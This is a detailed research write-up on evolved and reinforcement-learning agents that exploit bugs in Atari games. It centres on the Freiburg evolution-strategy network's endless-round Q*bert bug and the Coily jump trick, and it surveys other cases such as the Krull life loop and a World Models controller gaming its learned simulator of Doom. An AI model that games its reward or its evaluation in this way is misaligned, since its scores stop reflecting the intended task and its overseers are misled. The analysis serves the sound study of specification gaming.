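The idle actions at the start should have prevented this. Thirty random draws would cover about 19 of the 31 possible starts on average. A short wait probably changed nothing important in these games, so the network received the same screens, made the same moves and got the same score. Machado and colleagues had pointed out that the effect of idle actions varies by game and that they have no effect in Freeway.

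A network can get identical scores without having memorised its moves, because one that responds sensibly to every screen will also repeat itself if the game does. But 30 identical test games contain no more information than one, and they can't distinguish a good player from a fixed sequence of moves that happens to work.

Longer waits do disturb a memorised sequence. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, took networks that had evolved without randomness and made them wait for up to 499 idle actions. The scores changed in all 61 games except Pitfall, where the networks scored zero with or without the wait. One reason is that Atari games commonly advanced a random number generator once per frame, even on the title screen, so the "random" events depended on when play began. A program that always starts at the same moment therefore gets the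 same events each time.

The three canonical ES networks at "5 hours" were the only ones in the table whose Q*bert scores varied. In the middle run the variation was tiny, and the published numbers are enough to reconstruct it. All Q*bert scores are multiples of 25. The only combination of 30 such scores with a mean of 16,673.3 and a standard deviation of 6.2 is 28 games at 16,675 and two at 16,650. The wait at the start made a difference of a single cube, in two games. (The match also requires a divisor of 30 in the standard deviation, which favours the estimate of 981,000 for the bug.)

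In the best run, the wait made a difference of nearly a million points. The emulator and the network were both deterministic, so a given number of idle actions should either always lead to the bug or never do so. The "8 in 30" is therefore better understood as the share of starting delays that led to the bug than as the network's chance of success in any one game, which fits an exploit that depends on precise timing.

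Thirty idle actions remained the usual maximum long after this experiment, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) still calls it the default in most software. Some researchers no longer trust results that rely on it. *First return, then explore* (2020), which presents the exploration method Go-Explore, excluded work tested only with idle starts from its comparison with the best earlier agents. It also excluded work that reported only the highest score of a run, to avoid rewarding lucky games. The first rule would exclude the Freiburg mean, and both would exclude the near-million score.

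### The other seven games

No other game produced anything like the Q*bert result. Each cell below gives the mean scores of the three runs from best to worst, and the second column gives OpenAI's published result.

| Game | OpenAI, 2017 | Copy of OpenAI ES, "1 hour" | Canonical ES, "1 hour" | Copy of OpenAI ES, "5 hours" | Canonical ES, "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 994 | 3,040; 1,734; 1,522 | 2,679; 965; 885 | 4,940; 3,843; 2,253 | 5,879; 5,331; 4,581 |
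| Beam Rider | 744 | 792; 708; 691 | 775; 747; 720 | 4,617; 1,306; 714 | 1,591; 965; 704 |
| Breakout | 9.5 | 14.3; 11.8; 11.4 | 17.5; 13.0; 10.7 | 26.1; 19.4; 14.2 | 105.7; 80.0; 12.7 |
| Enduro | 95 | 70.6; 36.4; 25.3 | 84.9; 50.5; 7.6 | 115.4; 79.9; 58.2 | 86.6; 76.5; 69.4 |
| Pong | 21 | 21; 21; 21 | 12.2; 5.6; 0.3 | 21; 21; 21 | 21; 11.2; −9.8 |
| Seaquest | 1,390 | 1,006; 898; 887 | 1,307; 1,188; 1,171 | 1,424; 1,040; 960 | 2,850; 1,203; 947 |
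| Space Invaders | 679 | 1,191; 984; 845 | 897; 722; 571 | 2,327; 1,889; 1,707 | 2,186; 1,685; 1,648 |

For each of the eight games, the group paired the two methods' best runs, middle runs and lowest runs, which made 24 pairs. For each pair it used a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks both sets of 30 scores together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. After "5 hours", canonical ES was significantly better in 9 pairs, significantly worse in 7 and tied in 8. The old algorithm was about as good as the new one, which was the result the group had been looking for.

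The tally is less solid than the word "significantly" suggests. Each test compares two trained networks rather than two training methods, and playing more games with the same networks would not show what another training run would produce. Repeated scores are a further problem. Of the best Q*bert networks after "1 hour", one scored 8,275 in every game and the other 8,000. Under the test, this gap of eleven cubes counts as overwhelming evidence, although it may rest on one sequence of moves from each network.

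The test also doesn't measure the size of a win. The bug-finding network averaged twenty times as many points as the OpenAI ES network, but it probably beat that network's 12,775 in only 8 of 30 games. If all the low scores were below that mark, the OpenAI ES network does better on a Mann-Whitney test, with a p-value of roughly 0.001. Whether the bug made canonical ES better at Q*bert depends on whether one compares average scores or typical games.

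Longer training usually helped. Canonical ES improved significantly between the two checkpoints in 16 of 24 cases. But both methods spent long periods stuck at local optima, which are strategies that no small change to the network can improve.

Seaquest and Enduro were the clearest cases. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for oxygen. Most runs learned to dive to the bottom and fire left and right, hitting an enemy now and then until the oxygen ran out. In Enduro, a car race, most runs learned to accelerate and stay in the middle of the road, bouncing off any car in front. These strategies are easy to find and score far more than random play. A candidate with a more complicated strategy usually scores less at first, so the search discards it.

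The search often missed the need for oxygen, yet it found an obscure bug in Q*bert. These results are compatible because the group's networks did well where a small change in behaviour immediately raised the score, whether or not the result resembled good play. In Space Invaders, the best network hit the valuable mothership every time it appeared. In Alien, the network picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and killed them for points, but it did not respond when the invincibility ended. The group attributes both habits to its use of unclipped rewards, which made the most valuable targets stand out.

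Breakout scores were unstable in the same way as Q*bert scores, but on a smaller scale. The best network opened a hole at the side of the wall and sent the ball through it, a strategy familiar from RL agents. But it soon lost from other starts, so its scores had a mean of 105.7 points and a standard deviation of 158.

### Differences between training runs

The scores varied between training runs as well as between games. On Q*bert, the best of the three final canonical ES networks scored 51 times as high as the worst, although the runs differed only in their random numbers. The conference version calls this variation a weakness of both methods and proposes managing several runs together and giving more processors to the promising ones.

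Fuks and colleagues better measured how much results vary between runs by training canonical ES five times per game, with nearly the same settings and again on 400 processors for 10 hours. In Alien, the five final mean scores were 6,373, 4,581, 4,063, 3,926 and 1,372. The original three were all above 4,500, which made the method look much more dependable than it is. In Pong, the new runs ended between 0 and a perfect 21.

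The follow-up tested a way of starting with short games and lengthening them during training. It used nine games, which were Bank Heist, Phoenix, and all of the original eight except Q*bert, so the five repeated runs don't measure how often canonical ES finds the Q*bert bug.

The original experiment included more Q*bert runs than its main table shows. The group tested six parent-population sizes with three runs each, for a total of 18 canonical ES runs on Q*bert, in addition to the three with OpenAI ES. The group plotted the scores for all six sizes but did not report how many of the 18 runs found the bug. One of the three runs with 50 parents found it.

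The number of processors may not have been essential either. The conference version mentions preliminary experiments in which smaller populations of candidates still gave good results. It does not report whether these experiments included Q*bert or whether any of them found the bug.

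## What the program exploited in Q*bert

A network's very high score may come from good play or from any of three other causes, each of which needs a different test.

| Cause of the score | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled play | The network does what the game rewards players for, and does it well | The points come from progress, or from targets the game offers openly |
| Scoring loop allowed by the rules | The network repeats a cycle that earns points without progress | Every step of the cycle agrees with the manual |
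| Bug in the game | An error in the cartridge code hands out points or cancels a penalty | The game contradicts its manual, and does so on an original console too |
| Fault in the emulator | The emulator runs correct cartridge code incorrectly | The same play has a different result on an original console |

The causes can overlap, because a bug may make a scoring loop possible. A manual is also an imperfect guide to what the programmer intended, since a short leaflet leaves things out.

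If a player reproduces the behaviour on a real Atari, the emulator did not cause it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the emulator did, because the player may have got the timing wrong. The Freiburg network chose an action 15 times a second, which is hard to copy by hand.

### Space Invaders and Alien

The Space Invaders network's hits on every mothership count as skilled play, because shooting this bonus target is part of the game.

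The case of Alien is less clear. Arcade History, an online catalogue of old games, describes the 1982 cartridge as a maze game in the style of Pac-Man, in which the player crushes alien eggs. Picking up an item called a pulsar lets the player kill aliens for a short time. The maze holds three aliens and one pulsar at a time, and when the player takes the pulsar, the next one appears somewhere else. The catalogue advises waiting beside a pulsar until the aliens are very close, then grabbing it and attacking.

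The Freiburg network did something similar, but it went to the spot where new aliens appear. Chrabaszcz and colleagues remark that their networks sometimes pursued large rewards at the expense of a game's main objective, which in Alien is to destroy the eggs. A network that only hunted aliens and left the eggs alone would be in a scoring loop, but the rules allow this, and the behaviour described doesn't require a bug.

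### Jumping off the pyramid with Coily

In one of the two unusual Q*bert strategies, the network played normally until it had collected some points, then stopped working on the pyramid and let Coily come right up to Q*bert. It then made Q*bert jump off the edge. Coily followed and died, which earned the network 500 points, and the network repeated the cycle. Killing Coily seven times earns almost as many points as an ordinary first-level round.

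According to the Parker Brothers manual, players earn extra lives only by completing rounds, and the network was no longer completing any. This conflicts with the preprint, in which Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the points for Coily won the lost life back. If they did, the strategy would be a scoring loop within the rules.

Atari players have a simpler explanation: the network never lost the life. The Atari Compendium, a reference site for collectors, lists ten bugs in the Q*bert cartridge, most of them cosmetic. In one, credited to Tom E. Swingle, the player doesn't lose a life if Q*bert jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind. By repeating this, a player can stay on the first pyramid and score past 100,000, where the counter resets to zero. Each Coily is worth 500 points, so this takes about 200 of them.

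The Compendium lists the Freiburg trick separately as a similar glitch. There, the network made Q*bert jump off to the left instead, apparently from the left-hand cube just below the top. A picture in the Freiburg paper also shows Q*bert at the upper left.

A second player, FujiSkunk, described almost the same thing in a discussion that mckafka99 (2018) started on AtariAge, a forum for Atari enthusiasts. FujiSkunk wrote that if Q*bert leaves the top cube just as Coily lands on it, Coily jumps after him and the death "won't count against you". He said this works every time. He also described a less reliable trick, in which the player lures Coily to the top and then hops down the pyramid, back and forth across the gap in its middle, and Coily occasionally jumps off by himself.

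The trick gets rid of Coily without a flying disc and lets Q*bert hop off the side without losing a life, both of which contradict the manual. So if the players are right about the life, the strategy is best described as a scoring loop that depends on a bug.

None of these accounts explains why Q*bert doesn't lose the life. Coily's behavior is easier to understand, because he is supposed to chase Q*bert over the edge when Q*bert takes a disc. The code may send him after Q*bert without checking whether there is a disc.

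The trick yielded far fewer points than the bug behind the near-million score. No other network in the main Q*bert comparison averaged more than 16,673 points, about what 33 Coilys are worth, in a game that could last 28 minutes.

### A completed round that does not end

The other strategy looked like terrible play at first. According to a forum member called Atariboy, the network in the Freiburg group's video lost three Q*berts in quick succession by jumping off the bottom row. It then completed the first pyramid with its last one.

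About 20 seconds into the video, the cubes began to blink when a new pyramid should have appeared. No enemies were in sight. Q*bert hopped about, seemingly at random, while the score kept rising.

If the points came in steadily until the 28-minute limit, a successful game earned about 600 points a second, or a full round's bonus every five seconds or so. (The total of nearly a million also means that the Freiburg software kept counting after the cartridge's own counter had rolled over, if the Compendium is right that this happens at 100,000.)

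It is unclear whether the three lost lives mattered. One AtariAge member suggested that completing the level on the last life might corrupt something in memory, while FujiSkunk doubted that the number of lives was relevant. Losing them may only have used up time, so that Coily was in the right place when the round ended. Nothing in the search discouraged this, since losing a life doesn't reduce the score in Q*bert and only losing the last one ended an episode in the Freiburg experiments.

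The behaviour must come from a bug in the cartridge or a fault in the emulator. It contradicts the manual, so it can't be skilled play or a loop that the rules allow.

### Cartridge or emulator

Many players at first suspected the emulator. In an AtariAge thread that LS650 (2018) started the day the story broke, Atariboy questioned whether a program had found something no one else had ever seen. He thought faulty emulation was more likely. As an example, he said he had seen the tank game Battlezone continue after his last life, with an indestructible tank, on the AtGames Flashback, a modern console that plays old Atari games.

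Other players had similar doubts. One commenter on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018) said people had played the Atari version "to death" without seeing anything like it. On AtariAge, the member R.Cade tried to move Q*bert after completing a level and couldn't. Another member noted that ALE used an old version of Stella, around version 3. That version could well have had errors that later ones fixed.

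Within a month, on 28 March 2018, a player called gsampson35 replied to R.Cade in mckafka99's thread that someone had found the bug. A few days later he said he had a video of himself reproducing it on his own console. He followed the network's pattern of moves, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved. Q*bert could then move only in the bottom two rows.

The Atari Compendium describes further attempts and names Glen Sampson and Scott Stilphen alongside the three researchers. When players repeated the network's exact moves, both on a real console and in Stella, the pyramid became empty, but then a red Coily appeared, the strange round ended and the next one began normally. The Compendium attributes the difference between this short version and the lasting one to a slight pause before the first jump after the round is complete. Since gsampson35 included the pause in his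 instructions, the glitch presumably lasts with it and ends early without it.

The players also explored the glitched pyramid. Q*bert can climb higher if he jumps while his cube is blue. If he reaches the top, a black Coily appears with garbled graphics around him, and the round resets. Jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left returns the game to normal.

If gsampson35's video shows what he says it does, it rules out an emulator fault, because his console runs no emulator. The Compendium's account supports him. A worn-out console might also misbehave, but it is unlikely to do so in the same way as Stella, down to the red Coily. The evidence therefore favours a bug in the 1983 cartridge. This evidence comes from hobbyists, who published videos and instructions that others can check.

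### The memory-overwrite theory

In August 2018, an AtariAge member still hoped somebody would find the cause in the game's code. On 25 July 2020, another member, ChildOfCv, revived LS650's old thread with a possible explanation. It involves how the game moves Coily and two pieces of data that are next to each other in memory.

1. **The bonus timer.** At the end of a round, a timer counts down while the game pays out the bonus. When it reaches zero, the next round starts. The timer occupies one byte of memory, at the address $D0.
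2. **The list before it.** Immediately before the timer is a list of horizontal positions, which the game uses to draw the objects that come down the pyramid. The top row has no entry, because falling objects always land on the second row. A six-row pyramid therefore needs five entries. If the game ever wrote a position for a seventh row, it would overwrite the timer.
3. **Coily's countdown.** Coily's movement follows a countdown through 14 animation states. At state 7 the game picks his next cube, one step closer to Q*bert, and at state 0 it puts him there. Any number above 14 makes him stand still.
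4. **The double step.** The game freezes Coily at the end of a round by setting his state to 32, and it does something similar when Q*bert catches the green ball. If Coily was already past state 7, he has a target but has not moved yet. After the freeze, his countdown passes 7 a second time and the game adds another step to the target. He then moves two cubes at once, which players sometimes see after catching a green ball.
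5. **The seventh row.** The network completed its pyramid with Q*bert in the bottom row and Coily just above him. ChildOfCv's guess is that the double step then carried Coily past the bottom row and into row 7, which does not exist.
6. **The stuck timer.** The game now keeps writing Coily's horizontal position into the timer. The timer never reaches zero, so the round never ends and the bonus never stops.

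Suppose the last cube changes colour when Coily is in row 5 at state 4. The game has already set his target to row 6, where Q*bert is. The end of the round sets his state to 32. When the countdown reaches 7 again, the game still has Coily in row 5 and Q*bert is still below him, so it moves the target down again, to row 7. If the last cube had changed a moment earlier, at state 10, the countdown would have passed 7 only once and Coily would have landed in row 6 as usual.

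ChildOfCv's theory also explains why the pyramid looks empty while Coily's noises continue. Row 7 is off the screen, and the game plays the sound when it picks Coily's next move, whether or not he can move. He stays in row 7 because the game has no vertical position for that row to compare with Q*bert's.

A bug of this kind would need exact timing. The round would have to end during the second half of Coily's countdown, with Q*bert in the bottom row and Coily directly above. That fits the Freiburg test games, in which the bug's appearance depended on a short delay at the start. The theory does less to explain why a pause after the round determines how long the glitch lasts, or why a red Coily sometimes ends it.

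ChildOfCv called this "just a theory". He had not yet reproduced the bug on a system where he could look at the memory, and he asked whether anybody had a saved copy of a game in that state. Nobody seems to have confirmed the theory since. Someone could test it fairly easily by triggering the bug in an emulator that displays the console's memory and watching the byte at $D0. If the theory is right, the game will keep resetting that byte to Coily's horizontal position instead of letting it count down normally.

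### Press reports and earlier sightings

News outlets covered the result within days of the preprint and mostly presented it as new. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have uncovered either trick. Business Insider ran Leswing's *A computer was trained to play Qbert and immediately broke the game* under a headline stating that no human had ever broken the game in this way.

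Several reports were also confused about which version of the game the network had played. It played the original 1983 cartridge, which was itself a port of the arcade game. The BBC called it an updated version, and The Verge, in a passage that Slashdot reprinted, wrote of desktop ports of old Atari games. One Slashdot commenter concluded that the bug existed only in a "bad port" made for the experiment.

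This confusion affects the most widely quoted expert comment. Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade version, wrote on Twitter that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and that he didn't expect the arcade game to do the same. Knight's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q*bert bug* reported this under a subtitle saying that even the game's creator wasn't sure what was happening. But Davis said he couldn't comment on ports, and he had not worked on the Atari version, which Arcade History says Dave Hampton programmed. Davis's remark supports the view that the behaviour is an error, but it isn't evidence of the cause.

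The claim that the tricks were new is doubtful in the case of the jump off the pyramid. Swingle's version differs only in where Q*bert jumps, and FujiSkunk described his own version as something he already knew. The Compendium does not date Swingle's discovery, though, so it isn't proof that he came first.

The evidence that players had seen the endless round earlier comes from two players' memories. On 1 March 2018, an AtariAge member called Mr SQL wrote in LS650's thread that he had once seen this mode on real hardware but never knew how he had triggered it. The next day, FujiSkunk wrote in mckafka99's thread that he used to pull on the joystick while the end-of-level bonus was still running, to get a quick start in the next round. Sometimes Q*bert would jump off the bottom of the pyramid instead, and the next level would begin in a very different colour. This happened often enough that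 he concluded it was a bug in the game. As far as he remembered, Coily was always on the board. He always died before he could exploit the bug, and he never noticed the extra points.

Both players wrote after the news had spread and the video was available, which could have shaped what they remembered. FujiSkunk's account still deserves some weight because he mentioned Coily's presence more than two years before ChildOfCv proposed a mechanism that requires it. Dying early would also explain why ordinary players saw the glitch without learning how many points it could give. However, at least one other member who had played the game heavily as a child had never seen it.

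The only evidence dated before the news is the 2017 remark by Machado and colleagues about a bug in Q*bert, and it is unclear whether they meant this one.

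## Exploits in other evolutionary game-playing experiments

Evolutionary search found ways to score indefinitely in three Atari games four years before the Freiburg result. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) evolved players for 61 games, using far fewer resources than the 2017 and 2018 groups.

Each run lasted 150 generations of 100 networks, and each network played one game, for a total of 15,000 games. The Freiburg search, with 798 candidates per update, would have played that many in 19 updates. Episodes ended after 50,000 frames, or about 14 minutes, so a run could use at most 750 million frames, and far fewer in games where the player soon died. A companion web page with videos, also called *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, gives 250 generations, which is still only 25,000 games.

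The team compared four algorithms. Conventional neuroevolution (CNE) breeds networks of a fixed shape by mutation and crossover. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that also learns which combinations of changes tend to work well. NEAT lets networks grow new neurons and connections, and HyperNEAT evolves a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. The players received either the positions of hand-labelled objects, the raw pixels, or random noise unrelated to the game. The researchers used the noise to test how far a player could get by memorising moves.

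### Endless scoring in Krull, Elevator Action and Gopher

In Krull, a HyperNEAT network earned an extra life by surviving the Widow of the Web screen. It then lost that life while crossing the Iron Desert on a Fire Mare, returned to the web and earned the life back, scoring points throughout. Hausknecht and colleagues consider this a likely design flaw. Most Atari games award extra lives at score thresholds that rise steeply, so a player can't keep earning them at a constant rate. Krull awards one for finishing a sequence that the player can repeat. The loop follows the game's rules and doesn't depend on a bug. The Freiburg group first suspected that the Coily trick in Q\*bert was the same kind of loop.

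The paper mentions only HyperNEAT in connection with this loop, but perhaps NEAT and CMA-ES found it too. When given object positions, all three scored between 20,000 and 26,000 points in Krull, while the best planning algorithm, which could try out moves in the emulator before choosing one, scored 5,037.

In Elevator Action, CNE found a loop of timed jumps and ducks that dodges bullets and defeats enemies. In the video, bullets sometimes touch the player and the death animation starts, but he does not die. The companion page leaves open whether this is a bug in the game, and nobody seems to have answered the question. Networks that received only noise scored 30,300 and 31,120 points, nearly as many as the 32,460 that CNE scored with object positions. If they used the same loop, a fixed sequence of moves was enough to exploit it, and would have worked each time because every game in this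 experiment started identically.

Gopher is the weakest example of an exploit. The player guards carrots against a gopher, and a HyperNEAT network used fast reflexes and a shovel to protect its last carrot indefinitely. A human could hardly keep this up for long, but defending the carrots is the goal of the game, so this looks like skilled play in a game with no end.

One loop looks like a design flaw, one may depend on a bug, and one is probably neither. Loops appeared in three of the 61 games, or about 5 per cent, but the rate per run is unknown because the researchers don't say how many runs ended in a loop. The paper's appendix lists five trials for most combinations of algorithm and input, or roughly 2,200 runs in total. If each loop occurred only once, the rate was about one in 730 runs, but the Krull scores suggest it was higher.

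### Safe places and passive play

Milder exploits were more common. In the shooting game Beam Rider, an evolved player flicked the joystick left and right to stay between the lanes, where nothing could hit it. It had to leave this safe position to fire, so its scores stayed far below the best human scores. In Kung Fu Master, a CNE network stayed in place and attacked whatever came near, scoring 99,800 points. The best human score that Hausknecht and colleagues could find was 65,130.

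A quite different method led to nearly the same strategy. Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) evolved short programs instead of neural networks in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*. Each program had room for 40 simple functions, such as averages and comparisons, which turned the pixels into a joystick action. In each generation, the software made nine mutated copies of the best program so far and replaced that program if a copy did at least as well. Each run used 10,000 games.

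The programs were small enough to read, so the researchers could work out their strategies from the code as well as from the screen. The Kung-Fu Master program mostly alternated a crouching punch with a sideways step, and averaged 57,400 points. One of the researchers tried the crouching punch by hand and scored higher than he normally did. An early Centipede program held the joystick down and left and fired continuously, without using the picture. This kept it in the bottom left corner, which is safe from most enemies. Later programs dodged, but usually went back to the corner.

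Wilson and colleagues found these results disconcerting because the programs did not seem to have learned about the game. They blame the use of the final score, which lets a simple strategy with a good average crowd out more complex ones. But one program played Boxing actively, following its opponent around and trapping him against the ropes.

A safe corner is an exploit only if the designers didn't intend it, and they may well have meant the corner to be safe. Counting all such strategies would turn up exploits in most large evolutionary experiments, but counting only programming errors, such as the Q\*bert bug, would turn up very few.

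### A Defender score just under a million

Wilson and colleagues may also have found something much stranger without noticing. For the space shooter Defender, they report an average of 993,010 points over five runs, with a spread of only 2,739. The next-best agent in the same table, a version of A3C, scored 233,022. Evolved players in a 2014 study had scored between 12,000 and 37,000, and the best human score in that study was 550,000. The paper describes several of its programs in detail but doesn't comment on the one for Defender.

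The runs stopped after 18,000 frames, not counting those on which the software ignored the program's decision and repeated its last action, so each lasted just under seven minutes at most. Scoring 993,010 in that time would require about 2,500 points a second, which seems too fast to come from shooting at spaceships.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that the Defender score in ALE rolls over at a million, which the software registers as a reward of minus one million. The same happens in Asterix and Video Pinball. In Asterix, the rollover made a nearly perfect player look erratic because its score kept dropping back to zero. A Defender result just below the limit suggests that the software misread the counter, although a bug in the cartridge could have a similar effect. The rollover would also influence the search, since a program that stopped just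 short of a million would score higher than one that passed it.

Nobody seems to have checked which explanation is right. If the software misread the score, the points would not exist on a real console, so this exploit would differ in kind from the one in Q\*bert. In either case, scores in other papers may also have come from bugs that the papers don't report.

### Experiments that reported no exploit

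The Uber genetic algorithm is the most natural comparison with the Freiburg search because it also trained large networks using a lot of computation. Such and colleagues chose nine of their 13 games because OpenAI ES had done especially well or badly in them, and the other four because they came first alphabetically. Each reported score for the genetic algorithm is the median of five runs, with each run's score averaged over 200 episodes.

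| Game | Random search | Genetic algorithm, 1 billion frames | Genetic algorithm, 6 billion frames | DQN | OpenAI ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 143 | 263 | 377 | 978 | 112 |
| Assault | 649 | 714 | 814 | 4,280 | 1,674 |
| Asterix | 1,197 | 1,850 | 2,255 | 4,359 | 1,440 |
| Asteroids | 1,307 | 1,661 | 2,700 | 1,365 | 1,562 |
| Atlantis | 26,371 | 76,273 | 129,167 | 279,987 | 1,267,410 |
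| Enduro | 36 | 60 | 80 | 729 | 95 |
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 4,536 | 6,220 | 797 | 370 |
| Gravitar | 431 | 476 | 764 | 473 | 805 |
| Kangaroo | 1,099 | 3,790 | 11,254 | 7,259 | 11,200 |
| Seaquest | 503 | 798 | 850 | 5,861 | 1,390 |
| Skiing | −7,679 | −6,502 | −5,541 | −13,062 | −15,443 |
| Venture | 488 | 969 | 1,422 | 163 | 760 |
| Zaxxon | 2,538 | 6,180 | 7,864 | 5,363 | 6,380 |

Running the genetic algorithm six times longer raised its score in all 13 games, and most scores were still improving at the end. The Kangaroo score nearly tripled. But no score increased a hundredfold or more, as it would have with a bug like the one in Q\*bert.

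The random search column comes from a test of whether the genetic algorithm did anything useful. The team generated networks at random, with no selection or mutation, for about the same number of frames and kept the best. The genetic algorithm beat random search in every game. Random search beat DQN in Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, but DQN had trained on only a fifth as many frames.

Such and colleagues examined one of the random networks in detail. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving rows of ice to build an igloo and earns a large bonus for entering it. The network made 17 moves, down four rows and back up three times, avoided the enemies, and went straight into the finished igloo. It then did the same on a harder level and picked up food on the way. It scored 3,620 points, with a median of 3,170 in 200 further games that began with idle periods of varying length. This was ordinary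 good play, found by luck. If chance can produce a sequence of this length, it might also produce one that triggers a bug.

The team published videos of its evolved players and reported no exploit. Its episodes ended after 20,000 frames, or just under six minutes, compared with 28 minutes at Freiburg, so a scoring loop would have had less time to become noticeable.

Conti and colleagues, also at Uber, tried to help evolution strategies escape local optima. Their algorithms reward a player for novelty, meaning behaviour unlike that of earlier players. One version uses novelty alone, a second weights it equally with the score, and a third adds it only when the score has stopped rising. The team trained each version five times on 12 games, with about two billion frames per run.

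The paper reports no exploits in any game and describes how the agents played only in Seaquest. Like most of the Freiburg runs, the plain evolution strategy never surfaced for air. All five runs rewarded only for novelty learned to surface, but this raised the median score only from 960 to about 1,045. Rewarding both novelty and score raised the median to 2,330.

The Freiburg follow-up by Fuks and colleagues also reported no exploits, though the group evidently watched its networks play. They noted that a network with a good score in Pong can miss even easy balls. They also found that networks trained on short games of Space Invaders had never encountered the mothership, which appears later, and so had trouble learning to shoot it.

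### Q\*bert players that never finished a pyramid

Three of these experiments included Q\*bert, and none reported the bug. Given the scores, the lack of reports is hardly evidence that the bug was a rare accident.

| Experiment | Method | Q\*bert score |
|---|---|---|
| Hausknecht and colleagues | Eight combinations of algorithm and input | 695 to 2,165 |
| Conti and colleagues | Plain evolution strategy | 1,075 |
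| Conti and colleagues | Novelty only | 1,234 |
| Conti and colleagues | Novelty added when progress stops | 1,350 |
| Conti and colleagues | Novelty and score equally | 1,400 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Evolved programs | 770 |

None of these scores reaches the 3,100-point bonus for a finished pyramid, so the players rarely or never got far enough to trigger the endless round. The other trick, jumping off with Coily, doesn't require a finished pyramid, but a player that scored 1,400 could have done it at most twice.

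The novelty-seeking runs also missed the bug because their players weren't good enough at Q\*bert to reach it, though the search was well suited to keeping it if a player had found it. Conti and colleagues measured novelty by comparing all 128 bytes of the console's memory at every step of a game, and their measure favoured long games. A round that never ended, with the memory in a state that normal play doesn't produce, would have ranked very high.

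The Freiburg experiment is therefore the only one of these in which evolved players regularly completed pyramids. No later work with evolution strategies seems to have reported the bug, and the Freiburg follow-up did not include Q\*bert.

### Learned copies and other search methods

Evolution can exploit flaws in a neural network's imitation of a game, as well as bugs in the game itself. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to imitate a scene from the shooter Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the player scores by staying alive. They then used CMA-ES to evolve a small controller that trained only inside the imitation. In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the imitated monsters never fired, and fireballs that had begun to form disappeared.

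The controller's high scores in the imitation of Doom did not carry over to the real game. In the least random version of the imitation, the monsters hardly fired at all, and the controller survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps. In Doom itself it lasted 193, slightly less than a player that moved at random. Making the imitation more random helped, because the controller could no longer rely on the imitation's flaws. The Q\*bert trick, by contrast, works in the game itself.

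Other kinds of search can also turn up old bugs. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) used a tree search, which explores many branching continuations of a game, and found a previously undocumented bug in Montezuma's Revenge. In a room with a rolling skull, the player jumps left from a rope and touches the skull's platform. If he is carrying a key, it vanishes and he receives points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so he can fetch it and repeat the trick forever. The researchers had to make their software recognise the trick and abandon any branch that used it. Montezuma's Revenge had by then been a test of exploration for years, so a lack of reported bugs is weak evidence that a game has few.

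### Why the published cases give no rate

Much of what people know about such exploits comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). The organisers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. The Q\*bert exploit is one of them. Another comes from a 1997 student contest in five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. An evolved player made its first move very far away, and opponents that enlarged their copy of the board to include the move ran out of memory and crashed.

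The collection is good evidence that such things happen in many kinds of experiment. It can't show how often, because people sent in only stories about runs in which something odd happened, and the organisers then picked the best ones. Lehman and colleagues leave the question of how common they are to future work and suggest a survey of researchers.

Ordinary papers have the opposite bias. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers often treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the cause, and publish only the final, successful experiment. Surprise also seems too subjective for a scientific paper, and the exploit usually has nothing to do with the question under study. Stories therefore circulate by word of mouth, and details change. In the collection's version of the Coily trick, for example, the trick is a known bug and the jump costs no life. This contradicts the Freiburg preprint, even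 though two of the three Freiburg researchers co-wrote the collection.

The two Uber papers mention no such exploit, and that omission is probably a little stronger evidence than usual that none was found. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers and helped to organise the collection, and Lehman also co-wrote the 2014 study with the scoring loops. They were looking for this kind of story within months of running the experiments. If one of their Atari players had gained a million points from a bug, they would surely have included it in the collection.

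These experiments had too few runs to establish that exploits are rare. Most had five or fewer runs per game and method. If an algorithm has a 45 per cent chance per run of finding an exploit in a given game, all five runs will still miss it about once in 20 times. None of the papers reports that anyone watched every final player.

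## Scores and exploits of reinforcement learning agents

In October 2017, four months before the Freiburg preprint, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) reported an RL agent that averaged 572,510 points in Q\*bert, more than twice the 263,242 points of the best canonical ES network. The paper lists the score in a table of 57 games and does not comment on it. If the agent was using the endless round, RL had found the bug first, and the Freiburg result is weak evidence about which kind of method is more likely to find it.

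### Q\*bert scores from 2017 to 2019

Dabney and colleagues tested QR-DQN, a descendant of DQN, in two versions, QR-DQN-0 and QR-DQN-1. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, later retrained QR-DQN-1 to compare it with their own agent. *IMPALA* (2018), published in the same month as the Freiburg preprint, describes an agent that gathers experience from many games at once. Slightly outdated copies of the network play the games, and the algorithm corrects for the difference. Rainbow-IQN, from *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, adds to Rainbow a newer way of estimating future rewards.

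| Player | Q\*bert score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 164 | Dabney and colleagues |
| Human tester | 13,455 | Dabney and colleagues |
| DQN | 13,117 | Dabney and colleagues |
| Dueling network with prioritised replay | 18,760 | Dabney and colleagues |
| C51 | 23,784 | Dabney and colleagues |
| QR-DQN-0 | 26,646 | Dabney and colleagues |
| QR-DQN-1 | 572,510 | Dabney and colleagues |
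| QR-DQN-1, trained again | 17,574 | Rowland and colleagues |
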